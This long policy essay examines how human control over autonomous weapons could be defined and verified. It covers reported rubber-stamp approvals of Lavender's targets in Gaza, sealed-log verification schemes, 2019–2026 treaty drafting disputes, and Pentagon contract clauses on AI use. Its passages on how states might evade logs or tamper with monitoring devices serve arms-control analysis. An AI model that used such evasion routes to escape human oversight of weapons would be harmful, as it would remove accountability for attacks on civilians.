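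A reviewer's power to stop an attack depends on the chain of command as well as on the abort button. She has little such power if her superior routinely overrules her, or if she would lose her job for refusing too often.

### The reported use of Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military data system that, according to press reports, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for their likely membership of an armed group. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check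 that it was a man. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Ynet reports that this figure came from the intelligence unit's own random sampling.

The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. Under its procedures, an analyst must identify each target independently, an authorised officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing expected civilian harm. Neither Lavender nor Habsora, a similar tool for buildings, may be the only basis for selecting a target.

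Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) notes that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. One part of the IDF's denial looks doubtful. The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist, but Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

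If the officers' account is accurate, the approvals were too quick to pass a test based on review time. At 20 seconds each, one person could clear 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. No emergency such as an incoming missile required this pace. If the names arrived over six weeks, as the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* reports, about 55 analysts working eight hours a day could have spent half an hour on each. Twenty seconds would be less alarming if an analyst had already spent hours on the same person, which is roughly what the IDF's procedures require. The test should therefore count all the time people spent on the evidence, including before the final signature.

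The reported check also fails the test of information, because confirming that a target is male cannot show that he is the wrong man. No refusal rate appears to be public. With an error rate of 10%, thorough reviewers would have rejected about 3,700 of the 37,000 names, whereas a check of sex alone would have removed only the women. One officer said there was no mechanism for detecting mistakes. The officers could apparently stop an attack by refusing a name, but one told reporters that superiors were always pressing them for more targets.

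The IDF mostly describes what its regulations require, while the officers describe what they say people did, but both agree that humans approved the attacks. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch agrees that Lavender is not one. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover Lavender.

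The case still matters for such a treaty because it shows that counting the people involved establishes little about whether they exercised control. In both versions, an analyst or officer handles the name and someone authorises the strike. Both versions would satisfy a rule that required only a human at each stage and, on paper, the every-step reading too. They differ in how long those people looked, what they saw and whether they could say no, which only records or witnesses can show.

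### Reviews, tests, investigations and inspections

States have several possible means of proof, which reach different stages.

| Means of proof | Stages it reaches | What it reveals about a secret system | Acceptance by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Acquisition and later modifications | Nothing, unless the state shares it | A duty for parties to Additional Protocol I; few publish the results |
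| Test records | Design and testing | Little, though large trials are hard to hide | The December 2025 draft asks for tests, but not for disclosure |
| Sealed log of each attack | Activation to engagement, and planning if the log includes the orders | Nothing about a weapon that keeps no log | No duty in the December 2025 draft |
| Incident investigation | Use, and from there back to earlier stages | Hardware and perhaps code, if wreckage survives | Internal investigations only |
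| Inspection | Design, production, storage and deployment | Hardware at the sites visited, but hardly any software | Accepted for chemical weapons, not for autonomous ones |

A legal review covers a type of weapon, so even a published review would not show what an officer did on a particular occasion. In the December draft, GGE on LAWS only encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, subject to national security and trade secrets, so a government can explain how it reviews weapons without disclosing a review.

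Test records would be more informative, because they could show that a munition confuses two kinds of radar, or that nobody tested its recall function under jamming. The records become outdated when the software changes. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that militarily powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials, which a state would struggle to conceal. That argument is somewhat weaker now, because the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars, and Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones on the city itself since May.

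Investigators can start from wreckage or a victim and work back to the order, the training and the tests. But the December draft leaves investigations to each state's own mechanisms, and a state has an interest in clearing itself. Human Rights Watch sent the Israeli military detailed questions about its digital tools on 13 May 2024. By September the group had received no reply and was calling for impartial investigations.

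Unlike nuclear weapons, an autonomous mode emits nothing that inspectors could measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors told missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) adds that armed forces would consider an inspection of their control software much too intrusive, and that they could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. He therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously.

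### Sealed logs

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking human control after the attack instead. Their scheme, which Altmann updated in 2024, works as follows.

1. The operator's console records what she saw, her hands on the controls, her commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
2. Software computes a hash from the record. This is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters a single bit, and from which nobody can reconstruct the contents.
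3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash and the time of the command. A second one on the weapon receives the code by radio and records when the weapon fires.
4. An international organisation collects the codes. Months later, when the information no longer matters militarily, it requests the full record of certain attacks and computes the hash again.

If the codes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack. If the console's time stamp is earlier than the weapon's, the command could have caused the shot. Such a log would also help inspectors expose nominal control by showing what was on the screen and how many seconds passed before the operator pressed the button, though not whether she was thinking.

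The organisation could choose attacks to check at random or in response to a suspicion. If 5% of a state's logged attacks lacked human approval, a random sample of 59 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Such checks work only if every attack leaves a record, and a cheating state would probably use weapons without glass boxes. Inspectors would then depend on other signs. Altmann mentions reactions too fast for a human, and swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

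The scheme suits the every-step reading, which it was designed for. It works less well for the radar munition, because nobody approves the final target and the weapon destroys its own recorder. Altmann suggests having such weapons send their data to the control station just before they strike, but jamming could prevent that, and he lists these weapons among the problems still to solve.

A simpler log would be enough for the life-cycle reading. Before launch, the officer would seal the mission file, which contains the search area, time limit, target list and latest picture of the area, and store a hash of it outside her unit. Nobody could then claim after a mistake that the limits had been stricter, though the file would not prove that the munition stayed within the recorded limits.

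Altmann expects few technical or financial obstacles to glass boxes, since armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks and the necessary software is widely used. This argument is more convincing for recording an operator's commands than a machine's choices. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* lists auditable decision logs and the checking of remote software updates among the unsolved problems of autonomous combat systems. Tampering is also a concern, because glass boxes would spend months in the hands of the armed forces they monitor. Nuclear inspections face a similar problem. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) notes that the inspected state may have access to the measuring equipment when no inspector is present, and calls authenticating that equipment an open problem.

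The December draft contains no duty to keep sealed logs or admit inspectors. The July 2026 draft required a weapon's operation to be "traceable", which might imply a record, but a record that only its owner can read gives others little evidence that control was exercised.

### Mines and cluster munitions

Other weapons treaties contain limits that an expert can check by inspecting or testing the weapon. The CCW's amended protocol on mines requires anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a common detector to find them, the equivalent of 8 grams of iron. An engineer could check the protocol's limit on self-destruct failures by arming a hundred remotely delivered mines from a depot and counting the failures after a month.

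The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs, but Article 2 exempts a munition that meets five criteria. It must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. An inspector can check the weight with a scale. The exemption favours weapons that find their own targets because its drafters were concerned about unexploded bombs left in fields rather than about who chose the target.

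Gubrud and Altmann note that the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions rely on national reports, consultations and inquiries into suspected breaches, while the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, run by non-governmental organisations, acts as an unofficial verifier. Neither treaty provides for routine inspections of arsenals. These weapons leave distinctive remains, which makes their use easier to detect. A bomblet in a field is evidence that someone used a cluster munition, but a crater does not show whether a person approved the target.

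Drafters can write part of the duty of control as requirements for the weapon itself. They could require a munition to carry a mechanical or electronic timer that works separately from its main software, and a receiver for recall signals. An expert could test both. A ban on target profiles that represent people would be harder to check, but investigators could sometimes read the profile in captured weapons, as the Ukrainian experts say they did in Zaporizhzhia. Inspecting a weapon cannot show whether an officer used a recent picture or whether a reviewer felt free to refuse.

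### Whether an unverifiable rule is worthless

Altmann explains that verification matters for arms control because a side that secretly keeps a forbidden weapon could defeat the side that gave it up, and the fear of this tempts even honest governments to cheat. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise Congress and the president, called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for ways to verify it.

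States often accept rules that nobody verifies. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% have no oversight, which they think makes these agreements fragile. Gubrud and Altmann are more optimistic. They point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments invisible to X-rays and on blinding lasers, even though these have no compliance measures. But armies give up little by obeying those bans, so they have little temptation to cheat. Verification doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last, since the treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

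The rules on the conduct of attacks are a closer comparison, because a duty of control would mostly be one of them. No inspector can confirm in advance that a commander will weigh civilian harm honestly, but armed forces still teach proportionality, write it into their orders and employ lawyers to advise on it. Courts occasionally enforce the law on attacks afterwards. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, based on evidence from witnesses, experts and documents. A duty of control could work in the same way. A lieutenant could cite it when objecting to a superior who wants each target approved in 20 seconds, and a prosecutor could use it in a later case.

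This reply is good enough for rules that are easy to obey. A commander gains almost nothing by secretly using yesterday's picture when a new one is available, so training and occasional punishment may keep most officers in line. The reply is weaker for a duty to approve every target or keep a permanent link, because an army that secretly drops the requirement could gain a large advantage when communications are jammed. Governments that want those stricter duties therefore have more reason to insist on logs and inspections.

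However human control is interpreted, a treaty could require officers to seal a file for each mission. Investigators may never learn whether an officer thought carefully before launching a munition, but they can establish whether she sealed the file. If it is missing, she has breached that duty, and her government can no longer answer questions about the strike just by saying that a human was in control.

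## What happens when states agree on the words and not on the meaning

Investigators can check an officer's sealed file against a rule only if they know what the rule required of her. The GGE's September 2026 report would not help them much. The group's members agreed that complying with the law requires control over autonomous weapons, but in the last week of talks they still disagreed about whether a machine can exercise that control and whether a judgement before launch is enough.

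### Seven years of drafting

The group has changed its words for the human role several times since 2019.

| Date | Words for the human role | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, guiding principles | "human–machine interaction" | The United States had insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase |
| 2023, consensus report | Control, without "human" before it | Members agree that compliance with the law takes control |
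| November 2024, rolling text | Human control and judgement | "Human" returns, and judgement joins control |
| May to December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | A qualifier; the December text also has "across the lifecycle" |
| July 2026, draft report | "human judgement and control" | The qualifier goes, and a new sentence denies that the phrase implies constant direct control |
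| September 2026, final report | "control and human judgement" | "Human" no longer stands before "control", and references to design and development go |

According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 draft treated human control and judgement as essential to the use and effects of these weapons. The qualifier "context-appropriate" was added in 2025, despite objections from Israel, Russia and the United States.

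In March 2026 the American delegation proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations rejected this as too weak to protect civilians (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). "Good faith" has a precedent in the group's 2019 report, under which people make legal judgements in good faith on the information they have at the time. But an officer who studies a recent picture of the desert, thinks hard and launches a munition has shown good faith, judgement and care even though she cannot call the munition back. Pakistan explained the problem well in September by distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

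The chair circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July, according to UNODA, and later added suggestions of his own. By then the main clause no longer contained "context-appropriate", and a separate paragraph listed factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. He also dropped a reference to an "appropriate level" of judgement and control. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript, arguing that the level should always be sufficient and that only the measures for reaching it should vary. Dropping the phrase is a useful correction because "appropriate level" allows a commander to claim that her situation called for very little control.

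### Whether "human" belongs before "control"

The chair's main suggestion was to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". He said several delegations found "human" ambiguous when placed directly before "control". Israel said the old phrase suggested ongoing human control over the weapon. The United States said the group had never agreed on "human control", and that weapons have contained automated measures of control for decades.

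The word order therefore affects what counts as control. Suppose engineers program the radar munition to break off its dive when it recognises a clinic. On the American view, this could be a control measure that carries out an earlier human judgement. Finland similarly said that a weapon's onboard "self-control" could abort an attack after people no longer could. Pakistan objected that a text mentioning "control" alone suggests that a machine could control itself, when only people limit the area, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Norway said that "human judgement and control" was already a major concession, and Belgium recalled that it had started from "meaningful human control".

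To balance the change, the chair added that human beings exercise this control "directly or indirectly". Greece accepted the new order because this sentence makes clear who is in control. The sentence fits a timer well, because an officer sets it and the munition follows the setting. It fits the clinic less well, because perhaps nobody knew a clinic was there, and only the munition identifies it.

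Sri Lanka opposed the sentence for another reason, calling "indirect" control a "critical legal loophole" that would reduce control to programming before the mission. It said that weapons operating without continuous oversight undermine distinction and precaution. Sri Lanka came closer to the continuous reading than any other government that week, but it added that it understood the practical difficulties and would welcome a compromise.

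### Judging before launch and acting afterwards

The chair's sentence also said that people could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that the use of the weapon will comply with IHL. Delegations objected to this condition for opposite reasons. The United States and Israel thought it was too strict, since existing law does not require a specific determination of compliance and people cannot always make one. Norway and Pakistan thought it was too weak. Norway read it as suggesting that a determination before activation is enough, although the duty of constant care requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a good-faith determination would become a substitute for control, regardless of what anyone could do about the weapon afterwards.

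Ireland proposed instead that people must retain the "capacity to give effect to that judgement throughout the operation of the system". According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Singapore replied that this seemed to impose constant human control, which it said contradicts autonomy and is impossible when a missile is seconds away. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return.

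Norway read the Irish wording to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. It denied that the wording meant constant control. Norway's reading matters for the munition that searches for forty minutes while refugees walk into its area. The commander has done enough under the chair's wording if she judged the attack properly before launch. On Norway's reading of the Irish wording, the law may require her to judge again when she hears about the refugees, and she would then need a way to call the munition off. This interpretation is reasonable, but "throughout the operation of the system" expresses it poorly, and Finland suggested deleting those words.

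The dispute was narrower than it sounded, because Norway, Pakistan, China, Denmark, Ecuador and Stop Killer Robots all accepted that control need not be constant and direct. Bulgaria said that IHL "does not technically demand exercising human control in all stages" but requires control over a weapon's effects. In 2024 Pakistan had asked only for a power to intervene during all stages of use, so it could welcome a plain statement that constant direct control was unnecessary without contradicting itself.

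### What disappeared in the last two days

On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that Austria said had covered manufacturing and other issues. The December draft had dealt with the same matter by limiting the making, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. The chair explained in the United Nations transcript that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it sounds like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken obligations states already have. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. It was a serious loss for a rule that covers every stage, because the paragraph applied years before anyone launches a weapon.

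The group removed more text in the final hours. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organization attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. According to Brazil and the ICRC, the group also dropped the prohibition of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC had called that prohibition essential in August.

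One change of wording shows how two sides can accept the same words for different reasons. The United States wanted the text to refer to the rules of "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from the convention's preamble, so that nobody could derive a duty of control from other branches of law. The chair later used this phrase to describe the adopted clause. Human Rights Watch says the final text was narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. But Norway had said that the American wording seemed to mean much the same as the broader one, since it would include human rights law wherever that law applies in armed conflict. Both readings are possible, and the difference would matter to a police force that uses such a weapon during a war.

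The life-cycle reading also lost ground. On 1 September the European Union still wanted people to retain judgement and control throughout the life cycle. A week after the adoption, Cuba regretted that the report did not reflect its concern for meaningful control throughout the life cycle. The chair mentioned the life cycle only in connection with risk-reduction measures, which he described as relevant "at various stages". The 2019 guiding principles had used the same phrase about human–machine interaction.

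### Türkiye's statement

Türkiye made its statement on the afternoon of 4 September because it could not do so at the adoption. The chair then stopped the clock, so the report is dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood the references to control and human judgement as neither establishing "new legal standards beyond existing IHL" nor requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

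Hardly anyone disputed the second point. The first goes further, because it treats the clause as a description of what existing law already requires, and Türkiye denies that customary law contains a separate duty of human control. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Most members joined the consensus hoping that it would.

The chair promised to put the statement on record and asked whether anyone else wished to speak. Nobody did. Governments gave conflicting accounts of the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript. France said the report confirmed the two-tier approach, while Cuba regretted that the report did not reflect it. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves. Italy praised the recognition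 of "human judgement and control", although the group had just abandoned that word order.

The legal weight of such statements depends on the text they refer to. A state that joins a treaty can make a reservation, which changes its own obligations, or an interpretive declaration, which records how it understands them. But France had reminded delegates on 3 September that the GGE's text was not a treaty, and Portugal said that the delegates were neither codifying nor developing international law. The report creates no obligations that Türkiye could modify.

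A lawyer could still cite the September 2026 consensus on the statement in an argument about customary law, as evidence that states accept a duty of human control. Türkiye has made that argument harder by declaring that its consent does not acknowledge any settled custom.

It could also matter if the report becomes the basis of a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court may consult a treaty's preparatory work when the wording remains ambiguous. One government's understanding would carry little weight, because the court would be looking for the parties' shared intention. The chair's statement about paragraph 25 is better evidence, since he presented it as the understanding on which the whole group had worked. Colombia and Ireland have already treated it as part of the outcome. The chair made no comparable statement of a shared understanding of control.

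The part of Türkiye's statement that interpreted the measure on mission parameters seems to have become irrelevant within hours. A week later, France and Norway both listed restrictions on changing those parameters among the elements missing from the final report.

### Whether the phrase is too vague

Russia, the United States and South Korea had objected in 2025 that the phrase was too open to different readings. The September debate supports their objection, because delegations that all endorsed control could not agree on whether software exercises it or when people must be able to act. The American delegation argued that a shared understanding is especially important because the terms have no established legal status. Ukraine said that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but warned that some actors would use the ambiguity to violate the law.

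Article 36 had answered that the phrase is shorthand and that specific obligations must give it substance. Brazil defended the final report similarly, describing the listed measures as a baseline that gives effect to control and human judgement.

Open standards can work well in law, as "feasible precautions" in the same convention shows. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines these as precautions that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. The amended protocol on mines adds examples of what to consider, including fences, warning signs and alternatives to mines. Neither definition contains a figure, yet armed forces can teach the standard and military lawyers can apply it.

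However, "feasible" qualifies duties whose content is already clear. Two armies may disagree about how many minutes an officer should spend verifying that a truck is a military target, but both know that someone has to check. With "control", they may disagree about the activity itself. One army may think that testing the seeker thoroughly counts as control, while the other expects an operator with an abort button. More years of practice might not bring them closer, since each could keep doing what it already does and call it control.

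The specific measures can solve this problem only if states must take them. The ICRC called them a minimum for every autonomous weapon and noted that they are already general, with no maximum area or duration. Canada denied that they are existing or cumulative obligations. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances, and Israel wanted to introduce them with "where appropriate". The chair's draft said that the measures "include, inter alia" the items on the list. Norway praised this as a clever solution because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, but it leaves unclear whether a commander has to set a time limit.

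Some of the governments that disliked the vague phrase also opposed details that would have made it more precise. Türkiye welcomed the chair's proposal to stop mentioning the number of engagements, which it said is hard to fix in advance when several weapons operate together. Nigeria, Norway, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots wanted to keep the mention. China objected to "responsible" chain of command as subjective, but also wanted to reduce the limits on scale, duration and area to a reference to types of targets. A government can reasonably oppose a particular limit, but doing so weakens its case for rejecting the general phrase as unclear.

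The United States was more constructive than this criticism suggests. It considered the statement that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects too weak, because the law requires them to do so where necessary. It also named three measures it considers necessary in every attack: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting civilian harm. These are real duties that a military lawyer could apply. But an officer can complete all three before launch, so they do not establish what she must be able to do during the following forty minutes.

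The phrase's vagueness is therefore a good reason to attach binding duties to it rather than delete it. Without those duties, the comparison with "feasible precautions" does not hold.

### Control only where something else requires it

A dispute in early 2026 shows how a contract clause can mention human control without increasing it. Anthropic prohibits the use of its AI model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. Varella reports that the Pentagon pressed the company to change these terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In March the American military was still using Claude in its war on Iran and would reportedly continue until it had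 phased the model out.

A few hours after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Under the reported wording, the company's system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

Suppose the department wanted this system to choose the radar munition's targets. To find out whether the clause forbids it, a lawyer would first look for a law that requires human control. The American government holds that no treaty or customary rule does. She would then check the department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment, not control. If she distinguished judgment from control, as American diplomats do in Geneva, the directive would not trigger the clause, and the department could go ahead. If a judge treated the two words as equivalent, the clause might forbid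 the use, but the judge would first have to decide what level of judgment is appropriate for this munition.

The clause does make a breach of certain laws and policies a breach of contract as well, but it depends on rules that someone else writes. Unless the contract refers to the policy as it stood on a fixed date, the department could also narrow the clause by revising the directive.

Anthropic's condition is stricter because it applies whether or not any law requires oversight. The company would still have to interpret it, deciding whether an officer who sets a search area and a time limit has overseen the munition or whether someone must watch it in flight. A private contract is also a weak safeguard, because a customer who dislikes one supplier's terms can sign with another, as the Pentagon did.

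Drafters in Geneva could produce the same circular result. Israel proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly as long as the weapon's use complies with IHL. The United States would require measures of control "as necessary" under the existing rules on attacks. A government that believes those rules require no control after launch could accept either text without changing anything. But a clause that requires a working recall function or a time limit applies even to a government that denies any general duty of control.

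### The mandate of November 2026

Support for a treaty grew quickly during the autumn. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations after the September session. In the middle of the November review conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year.

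The talks failed shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, blames Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both American and Russian opposition. The 128 parties instead asked the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the work will continue until 2028 and that the experts will recommend whether the text should be binding.

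Leaving the legal form open will make it harder to write duties for each stage. The chair deleted the paragraph on manufacturing because he could use neither "shall" nor "should", and the new mandate does not solve that problem. A drafter who wants a ministry to test weapons under jamming, or an officer to use a recent picture, will face the same choice between "shall" and "should" in every sentence. The group could settle the legal form first, or agree on what people must do at each stage and choose the verbs at the end. The second is more realistic because Russia and the United States are unlikely to accept a binding form at the start.

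The consensus rule makes a strict reading very unlikely, because Russia, Israel, Türkiye and the United States would all have to consent to a requirement that a person approve each target or keep a permanent link to the weapon. States that want such a rule could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Singapore warned in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons. A treaty without them could still bind its members and influence other states, but it would not govern the armies most likely to use such weapons on a large scale.

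Governments in the CCW may find it easier to agree on what people must be able to do after launch. On 1 September the United States said it appreciated Ireland's concern about long gaps between a human judgement and a strike. It proposed adding measures, "to the extent feasible", for monitoring the weapon, calling off, suspending or redirecting an engagement, and intervening in other ways. Ireland, Norway and Pakistan wanted a firmer duty, but the American text also covers what people can do while the weapon is operating. The words "to the extent feasible" would allow the ship's gun, which leaves no time to intervene. They would also excuse a commander whose munition has no radio, unless the drafters add that a state must fit one where it can.
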